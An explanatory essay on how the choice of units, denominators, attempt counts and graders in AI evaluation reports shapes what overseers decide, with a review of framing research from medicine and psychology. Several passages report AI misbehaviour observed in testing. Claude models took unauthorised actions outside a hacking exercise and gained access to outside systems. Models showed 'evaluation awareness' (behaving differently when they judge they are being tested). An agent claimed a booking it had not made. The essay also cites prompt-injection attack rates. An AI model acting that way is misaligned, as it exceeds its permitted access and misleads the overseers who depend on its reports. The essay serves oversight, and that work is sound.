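# How units and denominators in AI evaluation reports shape the judgments of overseers

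## What stands behind a number in an AI evaluation report

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it or leaves it to work alone. Developers run most of these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run others. The results are reported as numbers, such as percentages, counts, scores, hours of work or dollars. Each number has a unit, which is the thing it counts or measures. Many also have a denominator, which is the total that a count is divided by to get a rate. If a model fails three times in a hundred tries, its failure rate is 3% and the denominator is the hundred tries.

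Most people who act on these numbers did not see the test. They read a figure in a long document, and the same log of test runs can yield a small percentage, a larger percentage or a count in the tens of thousands, all arithmetically correct.

Suppose a company has built an agent (an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a job in many steps) to handle email and files in an office. The company writes 100 test situations in which the agent could do something its user has not allowed, such as forwarding a confidential file, and runs the agent ten times in each. The agent misbehaves in 30 of the 1,000 runs, and all 30 come from eight of the situations. The previous version misbehaved 60 times in the same test.

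### Who reads the figures

An overseer is anyone who uses an evaluation report to decide whether to release, restrict or buy an AI system. Some overseers work for the developer. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI's staff compile test results on a new model for an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the company judges that the model has crossed a "high" capability threshold, its policy requires strong safeguards before release. Regulators, board members, corporate customers and outside reviewers read the published versions.

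The main published form of evaluation report is the system card, which a developer issues alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) is over 200 pages long and covers tests on topics from biological weapons to election questions. Anthropic ran most of those tests in-house, and says that outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions. A risk report covers all of a company's models at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its argument in a series of numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) is low.

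Outside evaluators also write reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, drafted a summary of its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

Some of this reporting is now a legal matter. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code's risk process applies again before a significant update. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and the European Commission can request information, access models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

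California's own law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports, according to AGORA's summary, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says these reports must include the assessment results and disclose any involvement of outside evaluators. Another firm, ZwillGen, advises that a published system card can meet the reporting requirement. So a table in a system card may be both a product announcement and a legal disclosure.

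An AI evaluation report can include a table of results that nobody has checked. Evaluation Cards, a public catalogue of AI test results, advises policymakers to treat a company's score on a safety test as a claim rather than an audited fact.

### Seven ways to report one test

The company with the office agent could put any of these statements in its system card.

| Statement | Arithmetic | What a reader cannot tell from it |
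|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved in 3% of attempts | 30 ÷ 1,000 | That eight scenarios account for all of it |
| Misbehaved in 8% of scenarios | 8 ÷ 100 | How many tries each scenario got, and how often the agent failed in the eight |
| 97% safe | 970 ÷ 1,000 | What the agent did in the other 3%, and how much harm it could do |
| 30 incidents | The bare count | Whether the company ran 100 attempts or 100,000 |
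| Half as many incidents as the previous version | 30 ÷ 60 | Whether incidents are common or rare |
| Three percentage points lower | 6% − 3% | Where the rate started; a fall from 50% to 47% is also three points |
| 30,000 incidents a day | 3% × 1,000,000 | That nobody observed them, and that the sum assumes use resembles the test |

An attempt is one run of a model on one task, or one try by an attacker. A scenario is one test situation, which testers usually run several times. These terms vary. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls an attempt a "trial" and a scenario a "task".

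A change in percentage points is the difference between two percentages, and a relative change is that difference as a share of the starting value. If the rate of misbehaviour falls from 6% to 3%, it falls by three percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. The same improvement can be reported as a rise in good behaviour from 94% to 97%, which is still three points but a relative gain of only about 3%. A company that wants a big number will report the 50% fall in misbehaviour.

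None of the seven statements gives the figure that might matter most to a particular buyer. The agent misbehaved in 30 of the 80 attempts at the eight bad scenarios, or 37.5%. An office whose daily work looks like one of those eight would face a risk closer to one in three than to 3%, while an office whose work looks like the other 92 might never see a problem. The buyer can't tell from any percentage which kind of office it is, so it needs a description of the scenarios.

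### What the testers counted

A person or program, which engineers call the grader, had to decide that 30 runs were misbehaviour and 970 were not. A grader can check what the agent wrote or what it did, and the two may differ. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Graders also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking test because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy, even though its solution was better for the customer than the expected one.

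Many graders give marks on a scale, and the testers then choose a cut-off. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses an example. Anthropic reported that 43% of the transcripts (full records of runs) in one audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed "evaluation awareness", roughly meaning that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape what it did. A grader marked each transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic counted marks of 6 or more. A cut-off of 5 or 7 could have given a different percentage from the same transcripts. cheema had read the system card closely and still found it unclear how common the behaviour was.

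This stage also removes information about severity. In the office example, an agent that sends a lunch menu to the wrong colleague and an agent that sends the payroll file to a stranger each add one to the count.

Other figures in these reports measure effort, and their units need explaining. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and developers charge by the token. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A frame is a single still image in a video or game. Researchers who train game-playing systems often count practice in frames, and an hour of play at 60 frames a second is 216,000 frames. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

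### How many tries, and how they average

A model that gets ten tries at a task has more chances to succeed, and more chances to do harm, than a model that gets one. Pass@k, a common measure of capability, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. The right number of tries depends on whose behaviour the test imitates. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), contrasts a single-trial test with one that imitates someone who asks for the same forbidden thing in hundreds of ways. Evaluators should tell readers which of these they ran.

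A real evaluation resembles the invented test. To see whether Claude would help with malicious coding, Anthropic wrote 61 prompts that the model should refuse and 61 that it should help with, and ran each ten times, for 1,220 attempts. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious ones, which means it did not refuse in about 59 of 610 attempts. The same 90.3% could result from as few as six prompts that nearly always got through, or from 59 prompts that each got through once. The first pattern would suggest a few specific weaknesses that engineers could fix, and the second a general unreliability.

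The method of averaging can also change a figure. With ten attempts in every scenario, the office company gets 3% whether it pools all 1,000 attempts or averages the rates from the 100 scenarios. Suppose its engineers instead ran the agent 50 times in each of the eight bad scenarios, and it misbehaved there at the same rate as before. They would record about 150 misbehaviours in 1,320 attempts. The pooled rate would rise to 11% even though the agent was just as safe as before, while the average over scenarios would stay at 3%.

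### Luck, and the thing compared

If the company wrote 100 new scenarios of the same kind, it would probably not get exactly 30 misbehaviours again. A confidence interval is a range around a measured rate that allows for this chance variation. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals calculated from the results would contain the true rate. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better.

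The interval around the office agent's 3% failure rate depends on what the company counts as a separate piece of evidence. If it counts all 1,000 attempts, the interval is roughly 2% to 4%. But ten runs of one scenario resemble each other and provide little information about situations the company did not write. If the company counts the 100 scenarios instead, the interval widens to roughly 1% to 5%, assuming the 30 failures are spread about evenly across the eight bad scenarios. The strength of the evidence that the fall from 60 failures to 30 is a real improvement then depends partly on how many scenarios the earlier 60 came from.

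The two versions must also have taken the same test under the same conditions. Anthropic found that a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding test, could shift by six percentage points between the setups with the most and least computing resources. That is twice the gap between the two invented agents. Revising a test can also reverse a ranking. On the older version of a set of virology questions, Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56; after an update, Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, which seems fair, but a reader who saw only one of the two tables would not know how easily the order flips.

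Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the updated test, which looks like a slight decline from Mythos 5. But that score is more than two and a half times the average of the human experts who took the test, which was 0.221. An overseer worried about weapons should care about the comparison with experts, which a headline comparing the new model with the old one would leave out.

Sometimes developers compare a number with a threshold and summarize the result as a label, which obscures the number and is easier to repeat than any qualification. In the system card for GPT-4o, an earlier model, OpenAI rated the model's persuasive ability "Medium" risk. Samadi points out that the text results had only "marginally" crossed the line from low, and that the voice results had stayed below it.

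### From the test to a million users

Multiplying 3% by a million uses a day gives 30,000 incidents a day, and the interval of 1% to 5% gives a range of 10,000 to 50,000. That range assumes the test resembles real use, which is more doubtful than the arithmetic. The company wrote its 100 scenarios to tempt the agent, and most office email contains no temptation. Singapore's AI safety institute holds that tests of a deployed system must be representative of its purpose and reflect real interactions with users. Tests designed to find faults usually don't meet that condition, by design. The true daily figure could be far below 30,000, or above it if real users encounter situations that the company didn't anticipate.

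Test conditions can differ from normal use in other ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with an interval from about 11% to 35%. But the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The rate therefore can't be applied to Claude's users in general, though the effects on people in those nine runs were real.

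Even with real incidents, the choice of total can greatly change the impression. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. It found the fourth in a batch that the scan had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Measured against that larger total, the rate for all four cases is about one in 120 million.

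Most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little opportunity to break into anything. The lower rate in the second search therefore does not mean Claude became two and a half thousand times safer. An overseer who wants to know how often a model does this when it has the chance needs a total closer to the 141,000.

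## Four views of how evaluation results should be reported

Researchers and developers take four main positions on how to report test results. Some want one standard measure, so that overseers can compare models. Others would report several rates side by side, because buyers and regulators need different ones. A third group would translate results into units or grades that people outside the field understand. Critics of all three approaches think presentation matters less than whether the test measured the right thing. Most people hold more than one of these positions.

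### One standard measure

An overseer comparing two models needs figures that measure the same thing. If one developer reports the share of single attempts that succeed, and another reports the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts, the second model can look much better even when the two are equally good. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in detail for a standard in *Don't Pass@k*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR. They argue that evaluation methods shape which models people adopt, what counts as progress and where money goes, and that common measures are too unstable to guide these judgments.

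Hariri and colleagues mainly criticize pass@k, which gives a model several tries at each task. Engineers first used it for computer code, and it has since spread to mathematics and safety tests. On a test with a few dozen questions, a handful of lucky answers can change the models' ranking. They would replace pass@k with average accuracy, which is the same as pass@1, plus a range showing its uncertainty.

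The method is Bayesian, so it starts from an assumption about what is likely and updates it with the test results. By default, it assumes that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely on each question. For right-or-wrong answers, this is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each question's results. A model that answers a question correctly in eight of ten attempts gets 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. Over a whole test, the estimate is (1 + N × a) ÷ (N + 2), where N is the number of attempts at each question and a is the plain average accuracy. Models with the same number of attempts get the same adjustment, so they rank in the same order as under the plain average.

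The method adds a credible interval to the plain average. This is a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, such as 95%, if the starting assumption is sound. The method works on small tests, where common shortcuts can produce ranges that run below 0% or above 100%. Hariri and colleagues recommend not declaring a winner when the intervals overlap. Testers can also use the method with graded marks, for example to give partial credit or to treat a refusal differently from a wrong answer.

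To check it, they simulated 11 models as sets of biased coins with known success rates. Each simulated model answered 30 questions up to 80 times. Average accuracy found the true order with fewer attempts than pass@k did, although every measure eventually found it. Separating models with similar success rates still took a lot of data. For two simulated models with true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%, the method got the order right 84% of the time after 80 attempts at each question. Reaching 95% confidence took about 199 attempts per question, or nearly 6,000 per model.

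The researchers then ran real language models 80 times on each question from four mathematics contests. On the 2025 Harvard-MIT contest, the ranking of 11 models by average accuracy settled after about 44 attempts per question, while the ranking by the best version of pass@k took about 70. On the 2025 AIME, an American contest, the ranking by average accuracy had not settled after 80 attempts. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the AIME results, 20 models shared 11 places.

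These tests somewhat favour average accuracy, because it also defined the correct ranking. *AGPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses pass@k to measure what a model is able to do, because average scores mainly reflect the answers it is most likely to give. A regulator who asks whether a model could ever help design a pathogen has a similar interest. The drawback, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), is that when k is very large, the measure shows only whether the model has any chance of solving each task, not how reliably it does so.

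The default assumption also inflates the rates of rare failures, which many safety tests look for. The invented office agent misbehaved in 30 of 1,000 attempts, or 3%. The formula gives a rate of 10.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 12%, well above the observed 3%. This happens because the formula adds an imaginary failure even to the 92 scenarios that had none. The previous version's 6% becomes 13.3%, so the two versions stay in the right order, but the fall between them shrinks from a half to about a fifth. Testers can fix this by assuming at the start that failures are rare, which the method allows. They would then have to tell readers what they assumed, and the measure would be a little less standard.

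### Several rates side by side

Anthropic's system cards take a different approach, reporting how often prompt injection attacks succeed after one attempt and after repeated attempts. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what four companies published. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave attack success rates after one, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after one and 200 attempts in tests of coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

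The argument for reporting several rates is that attackers and customers differ. An attacker with a malicious web page gets one try when a user happens to visit it, while one who can email an office assistant every hour gets hundreds. A company that lets a model write code in a closed environment also faces different risks from one that lets it operate a whole desktop. In the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reported, all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment failed, while on a graphical interface without safeguards the success rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. A company that saw only the average of those results would overestimate the risk in the coding environment and underestimate it on the desktop.

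The length of the conversation matters too. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, argues that a success rate from single messages may not be enough to base security decisions on. The models ranked differently when Conley and Chang added tests in which the attacker continues the conversation. Results can also depend on how people reach a model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where safety instructions accompany each conversation, than through the programming interface without them. A business that builds a product on the interface without those instructions shouldn't rely on the website's rate.

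The drawback is a crowded table. A developer that tests four settings at three attempt counts, with and without safeguards, has 24 success rates for one kind of attack. Most readers will remember one, probably chosen by somebody else. VentureBeat put a single figure, 31%, in the headline of its own comparison. If each company also chooses its own settings and attempt counts, an overseer can't compare two companies. An agreed set of columns would solve much of that problem and bring this position close to the case for a standard measure.

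### Units that people already know

A parent deciding whether a teenager should use a chatbot is unlikely to read a table of attack success rates. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. Researchers usually publish results as leaderboards, overall scores and technical papers, which users, parents, teachers, doctors and policymakers rarely consult. Developers write their own system cards and similar documents, which focus on technical performance. The paper's model for better reporting is the nutrition label on food, a standard summary that shoppers can use without knowing any food science. METR's time horizon also uses a familiar unit, hours of human work, to describe what a model can do. Reports could describe harm in familiar units too, such as money lost or people affected.

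ImpactBench tests how chatbots might affect their users' wellbeing. One AI model plays a teenage or adult user for up to six turns and presses the chatbot towards a bad response. Another model then judges whether a particular behaviour occurred. Some of the test's 809 metrics measure good behaviour, such as encouraging users to think for themselves, and others measure whether the chatbot avoids bad behaviour, such as flattery or claiming to understand the user better than their friends do. In one conversation, a simulated student near a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. After some pressure, the model wrote the whole essay. Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the good behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the bad ones 53.1% of the time.

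The "AI Nutrition Label" turns these results into school grades. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− overall and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+. Sonnet does worse than Luna at avoiding toxicity, with a C against a B+, and both do badly at promoting learning, with a D− and an F. Readers can go from the grades to the individual metrics and scenarios. A parent or teacher would find this far easier to use than a 200-page system card.

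However, the grades can exaggerate small differences. The overall B− and C+ stand for scores of 0.71 and 0.69, and readers who went to American schools are likely to see a bigger difference between a B and a C than a gap of 0.02 justifies.

The gap also depends on the choice of denominator. ImpactBench draws its metrics from 26 benchmarks of very different sizes, and its main results count every conversation equally. Two of the benchmarks supply 183 of the 349 metrics for bad behaviour, so they dominate that score. With this weighting, Luna avoids bad behaviour more often than Sonnet, by 66.3% to 63.6%. If each benchmark counts equally instead, Sonnet leads by 59.3% to 58.5%. Luna keeps a small lead on good behaviour, and the average of the two rates is then 65.4% for both models. Reweighting the same conversations therefore removes the difference between a B− and a C+. Archiwaranguprok and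 colleagues publish both weightings and treat the detailed results as more informative than the totals, but the letter grades alone don't show the effect of the weighting.

The conversations can't show whether the chatbot makes students learn less, though an F for learning also suggests that it does. They are stress tests, and the researchers warn that the failure rates don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. They also point out that a pass on a metric for supporting independence doesn't mean that users become more independent. The verdicts are open to dispute too, since pairs of experts agreed between 44% and 73% of the time on the four metrics that several outside experts reviewed. Reviews of this kind check the conversations and the scoring, not whether a parent would read the label correctly.

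### What the test measured

Critics of all three approaches can object that a clear figure is of little use if the measurement behind it is unsound. For example, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used HarmBench, a set of 400 requests that a model should not help with, and collected one response to each request from each of six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled every response as harmful or not under 12 different sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm.

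The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the grader labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the grader's instructions. For the lower figure, the grader took on the role of an expert and checked each response claim by claim. For the higher one, it had no such role and gave a single overall verdict. Wording still accounted for most of the difference, since differently worded instructions with the same expert role and claim-by-claim method gave 33.3%.

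Readers could not have learned this from a confidence interval. For 400 responses, an ordinary 95% interval around 13.3% runs from about 10% to 17%, and one around 37.5% runs from about 33% to 42%. Under the rule about overlapping intervals, an overseer would conclude that the two rates came from models that clearly differed in how dangerous they were, although both rates are for DeepSeek V3. Hariri and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals cover only chance variation and can't correct a biased set of questions or a badly specified grading scheme.

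The problem affected some models and topics more than others, though. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 sets of instructions, but models in the middle of the ranking changed places. Most of the movement came from requests about copyright, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful. The rate for those requests moved by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. An overseer who worries mainly about weapons therefore has less reason to distrust the figures than the headline result suggests. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so the study can't show which instructions were right.

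The conditions of a test can matter as much as its grader. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant 401 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks on bias and safety. They used both the ChatGPT website and the programming interface that most testers use, with web search on and off, and asked each question three times in each condition. On the safety benchmark without search, the model was 88.5% accurate through the programming interface and 85.9% through the website. With search on, it was 80.6% accurate through the programming interface and 84.4% through the website. A developer could therefore truthfully report either one as the better performer, depending on the search setting.

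Repeating a question also changed the answer, with the three runs disagreeing on 21% of the questions in the least consistent condition. A plain accuracy figure doesn't reveal this, since a model that is right two times in three on every question can score the same as one that is always right on two thirds of them. Encarnación and colleagues also found that the model sometimes refused a question in one run and answered it in another, and they argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That argument is sound, but their evidence is thin because the model refused only six times in 4,812 responses. The study also covers just one model family.

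Broader reviews suggest that weak measurement is common. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission, gathers about 110 publications that criticise AI benchmarks. The problems include poor documentation, tests that don't measure what their names suggest, and safety scores that mostly track general ability. Because the researchers looked for criticism, their collection can't show how common each problem is. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a different review, of 445 benchmarks, which found that only 16% came with any statistical testing and about 22% had no definition of what they were meant to measure.

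The layout would still matter even with better measurement. A reader who sees only "13.3%" cannot know that different instructions would have given 37.5%. Zhang suggests, among other things, that testers should publish the grader's exact instructions and could give the range of results across several wordings. Encarnación and colleagues similarly want evaluators to report repeated runs and to test the product people use as well as the programming interface.

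### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the format of a result changes what experts decide. If a trained regulator makes the same decision after reading "3% of attempts" as after reading "30 incidents", testers should spend their effort on better tests. If the decisions differ, the format could affect which models reach the public. Zhang and Hariri and colleagues studied models and graders, so their results can't settle this question, which requires experiments on readers.

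People also disagree about which attempt count fits which decision. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), another paper on training models, describes the choice from a developer's side. The success rate of single attempts reflects what a user gets from one question, while pass@k gives a model credit for rare successes. The paper stops at 32 attempts because, with too many, a model will eventually reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. Such lucky successes are a defect in a test of mathematical ability, but they are much of what a security test is meant to detect, since an attacker who gets in by luck has still got in. It is therefore hard to defend using the same attempt count for every purpose, though an overseer could still insist on a fixed count for each one.

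The choice of denominator is harder to settle because it involves a judgement about what matters. ImpactBench's two weightings are both reasonable, and statistics can't determine which is fairer to Luna and Sonnet. Counting every conversation equally gives more influence to topics that happen to have many metrics, while counting every benchmark equally gives a benchmark with a single metric for bad behaviour as much weight as one with 109.

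People also disagree about familiar units, such as a school grade or an hour of work, because these carry associations from ordinary life, some of which will be wrong for an AI model. Supporters of plain labels can reply that percentages mislead people too. A buyer may well take a 3% failure rate in a stress test as the risk in their own office. The useful comparison is therefore between the mistakes people make with labels and those they make with tables.

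Finally, a fixed measure gives developers a target. Eriksson and colleagues list the gaming of results among the systemic flaws of benchmarks and describe how far companies will go for a good score. By one estimate, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. But a developer free to choose its measure can also game the report, by waiting for the results and publishing the most flattering figure. Hariri and colleagues see a similar risk in their own method, since a tester could pick the starting assumption, marking scheme or sample that makes a model look best. New questions from outside testers would make it harder to train for the test, and a rule fixing the measure in advance would prevent developers from choosing it after seeing the results.

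## How units and denominators change what people decide

Marketing researchers, psychologists and doctors have tested for decades whether the form of a number changes what people decide, in studies about warranties, snacks, crime statistics and drugs. They usually split people at random into groups, give each group the same fact in a different form, and compare the answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the form made the difference.

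### Months, kilojoules and carbon

A nine-year warranty is 29% longer than a seven-year one in any unit, but the gap is 2 when measured in years and 24 when measured in months (108 versus 84). *How to make a 29% increase look bigger* (Briers, Pandelaere and Lembregts, 2011) found that consumers see a bigger difference on a scale with more units, which is called the unit effect, and that such a scale makes them switch to the higher-quality option.

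In one experiment, people leaving the laboratory could take a free apple or Twix bar. Researchers told some of them that the apple had 59 kilocalories and the Twix 246, and told others that the apple had 247 kilojoules and the Twix 1,029. The Twix has about four times the energy of the apple in either unit, but the difference is 187 in kilocalories and 782 in kilojoules. More people took the apple when the figures were in kilojoules, according to a University of Chicago summary, *Pay attention! Many consumers believe 36 months is longer than 3 years* (2011).

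These people made a real choice, which is better evidence than a rating on a questionnaire. The stakes were tiny, though, and the effect disappeared when people paid close attention to the information or when the researchers reminded them that the same quantity could be expressed in another unit. If an AI company reports a fall from 600 to 300 failures per 100,000 attempts, instead of from 0.6% to 0.3%, the larger numbers might impress a hurried board member but make no difference to a reviewer who checks the units.

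Being good with numbers may not protect people from this effect. Cadario, Parguel and Benoit-Moreau (2016), in *Is bigger always better?*, also found it with carbon emissions figures in car advertisements, and reported that highly numerate people may be more prone to it. Perhaps people who are comfortable with numbers give them more weight, even when their size depends on an arbitrary unit. The finding is tentative and comes from people looking at advertisements rather than doing their jobs, but it is a reason not to assume that technically trained overseers are immune.

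### Miles per gallon

Some units mislead in a different way, because the quantity that matters is in the denominator. Americans, for example, measure fuel economy in miles per gallon. Suppose two households each drive 10,000 miles a year. One replaces a car that gets 10 miles per gallon with one that gets 20, and its fuel use falls from 1,000 gallons to 500. The other goes from 25 miles per gallon to 50, and its fuel use falls from 400 gallons to 200. The first household saved two and a half times as much fuel as the second, even though it gained only 10 miles per gallon and the second gained 25.

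The fuel a car uses is the distance driven divided by its miles per gallon, so each extra mile per gallon saves less fuel than the one before. *The MPG Illusion* (Larrick and Soll, 2008, *Science*) found that people tend to judge the saving by the difference in miles per gallon, and so undervalue replacing the least efficient cars. People chose better when they saw how much fuel each car used over a fixed distance.

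AI reports can create the same problem. Suppose one agent improves from one failure in every 20 attempts to one in every 40, and another improves from one in 500 to one in 1,000. Over 10,000 attempts, the first improvement prevents 250 failures and the second prevents 10. Yet the second looks far larger because it adds 500 attempts between failures, while the first adds only 20. Figures in the form "tasks per dollar" can mislead in the same way when a buyer wants to know the total cost.

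It makes more sense for the company to do the division once than to leave it to every reader. Reminding readers that other units exist would not be enough here, because even those who see that 84 months is seven years would still have to divide to compare the two agents.

### Large bases and bare counts

Ratio bias is the tendency to judge a risk by the numerator of a fraction and neglect the denominator. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when told it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told it kills 24.14 out of 100, even though the second death rate is nearly twice the first.

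In a 2018 survey experiment, researchers looked for this bias in how people read official statistics. They gave 841 American adults the national figures for violent crime and infant deaths. Each person saw each figure in one of six forms and rated the risk from 0 to 10.

| Form | Violent crimes | Average risk rating | Infant deaths | Average risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare count | 1,223,265 | 5.7 | 23,215 | 5.0 |
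| Per 1,000,000 people or births | 4,000 | 5.2 | 5,821 | 4.3 |
| Per 100,000 | 400 | 5.1 | 582.1 | 4.8 |
| Per 10,000 | 40 | 5.0 | 58.2 | 4.7 |
| Per 1,000 | 4 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Per person or birth | 0.004 | 4.3 | 0.0058 | 3.5 |

For crime, risk ratings fell steadily as the numbers got smaller, as ratio bias predicts, but the steps were small. Compared with the usual rate per 100,000, only the decimal per person produced a clearly lower rating, and the higher rating for the bare count was borderline. The ratings for infant deaths didn't follow this pattern, because the rate per million was rated lower than the rates per 100,000, per 10,000 and per 1,000. In both cases, the form of the figure explained only about 3% of the variation in risk ratings. People who rated themselves as good with numbers were no less affected than others.

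The decimals may also have received low ratings because few people ever see a figure like 0.004 violent crimes per inhabitant, so some may have read it as almost nothing.

Health researchers have also found the bias inconsistently. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reviewed experiments in which patients or other members of the public read about a single risk. In one group of five comparisons, changing the base altered the perceived probability only once. In another experiment, a larger base increased worry about two rare side effects but not about two more common ones. If that pattern is general, it matters for AI safety tests, where the worst failures are usually rare.

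A well-supported finding in the same review is that people perceive a "1 in 10" chance as larger than "10 in 100" or 10%. Thirteen comparisons showed this effect, and six showed no difference. The effect is hard to reconcile with ratio bias, because "1 in 10" has the smaller numerator. So a developer that changes "3 in 100" to "30 in 1,000" will probably have little effect on how worried readers feel. Writing "1 in 33" or publishing a bare count is more likely to affect them.

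### Twenty patients out of a hundred

An AI overseer's job is more like a forensic clinician's than a shopper's. Forensic clinicians judge whether psychiatric patients are likely to hurt someone. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. The clinicians read summaries of hospital cases, judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge, and rated each patient as high, medium or low risk.

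Clinicians who answered with a frequency, such as 20 out of 100, gave lower estimates on average than those who answered with a probability. But at any given likelihood, they judged a patient to be a higher risk if the figure was a frequency. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up study, found that clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely".

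The answer scale also affected the clinicians' estimates, which were lower when Slovic and colleagues offered a scale with more room for small probabilities. Instruction in how to make such judgements did not remove the effect.

*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, also found that people gave lower estimates when they answered in frequencies. In that format, 54% of forecast users and 53% of forecasters took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less. Only 18% of users did so when they answered in percentages. An AI company that asks experts how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack could therefore get a different number depending on whether they answer in frequencies or percentages, before any overseer reads the report.

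Slovic and colleagues suggested that a frequency such as "20 out of 100 patients" calls up more frightening images than "20%" because it makes readers think of actual violent people. *Communicating Violence Risk* tested this on 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. If images are the cause, a vivid description of the violence should have the same effect as a frequency. Both made the psychologists more cautious, but only those who worked in forensic facilities.

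The format affected the psychologists who work in settings where violence risk is a daily concern, which suggests that experience may not protect people from the effect. But the sample of 226 was fairly small, and splitting it by format and again by workplace leaves small groups. Differences that appear in only one such group often fail to recur.

Experiments on the public are less clear. Ancker and colleagues found five usable comparisons of percentages with frequencies such as "10 in 100", and people didn't see the two as different in size in any of them. This conflicts with the clinicians' results less than it seems to, because the comparisons measured how large people thought the chance was, not how they felt about it, and images of violence should affect feelings most.

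*Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* is harder to reconcile with the review. In three of four imagined situations, people rated their own risk of side effects higher after reading a frequency than after reading a percentage. With both formats, they also rated it well above the stated risk. The answer scale may explain part of this overestimate, because it accepted only whole percentages and two of the stated risks were 0.1% and 0.01%.

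### Half the risk, or one point less

The strongest evidence concerns relative and absolute changes. Cochrane, which reviews medical research, gives the example of an osteoporosis drug that reduces the share of people who break a hip within three years from 10% to 5%. This is a relative reduction of 50% and an absolute reduction of five percentage points. Doctors also use the "number needed to treat", which is 20 here because 20 people must take the drug to prevent one fracture.

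Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011) combined 35 studies of health professionals and the public. Readers thought relative reductions were larger than absolute ones and found them more persuasive, with a difference in persuasiveness of 0.66 standard deviations. The average person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than roughly three quarters of those who saw the absolute one, yet the two groups understood the information about equally well. The number needed to treat made the benefit look smallest. Overall, health professionals reacted no differently from the public.

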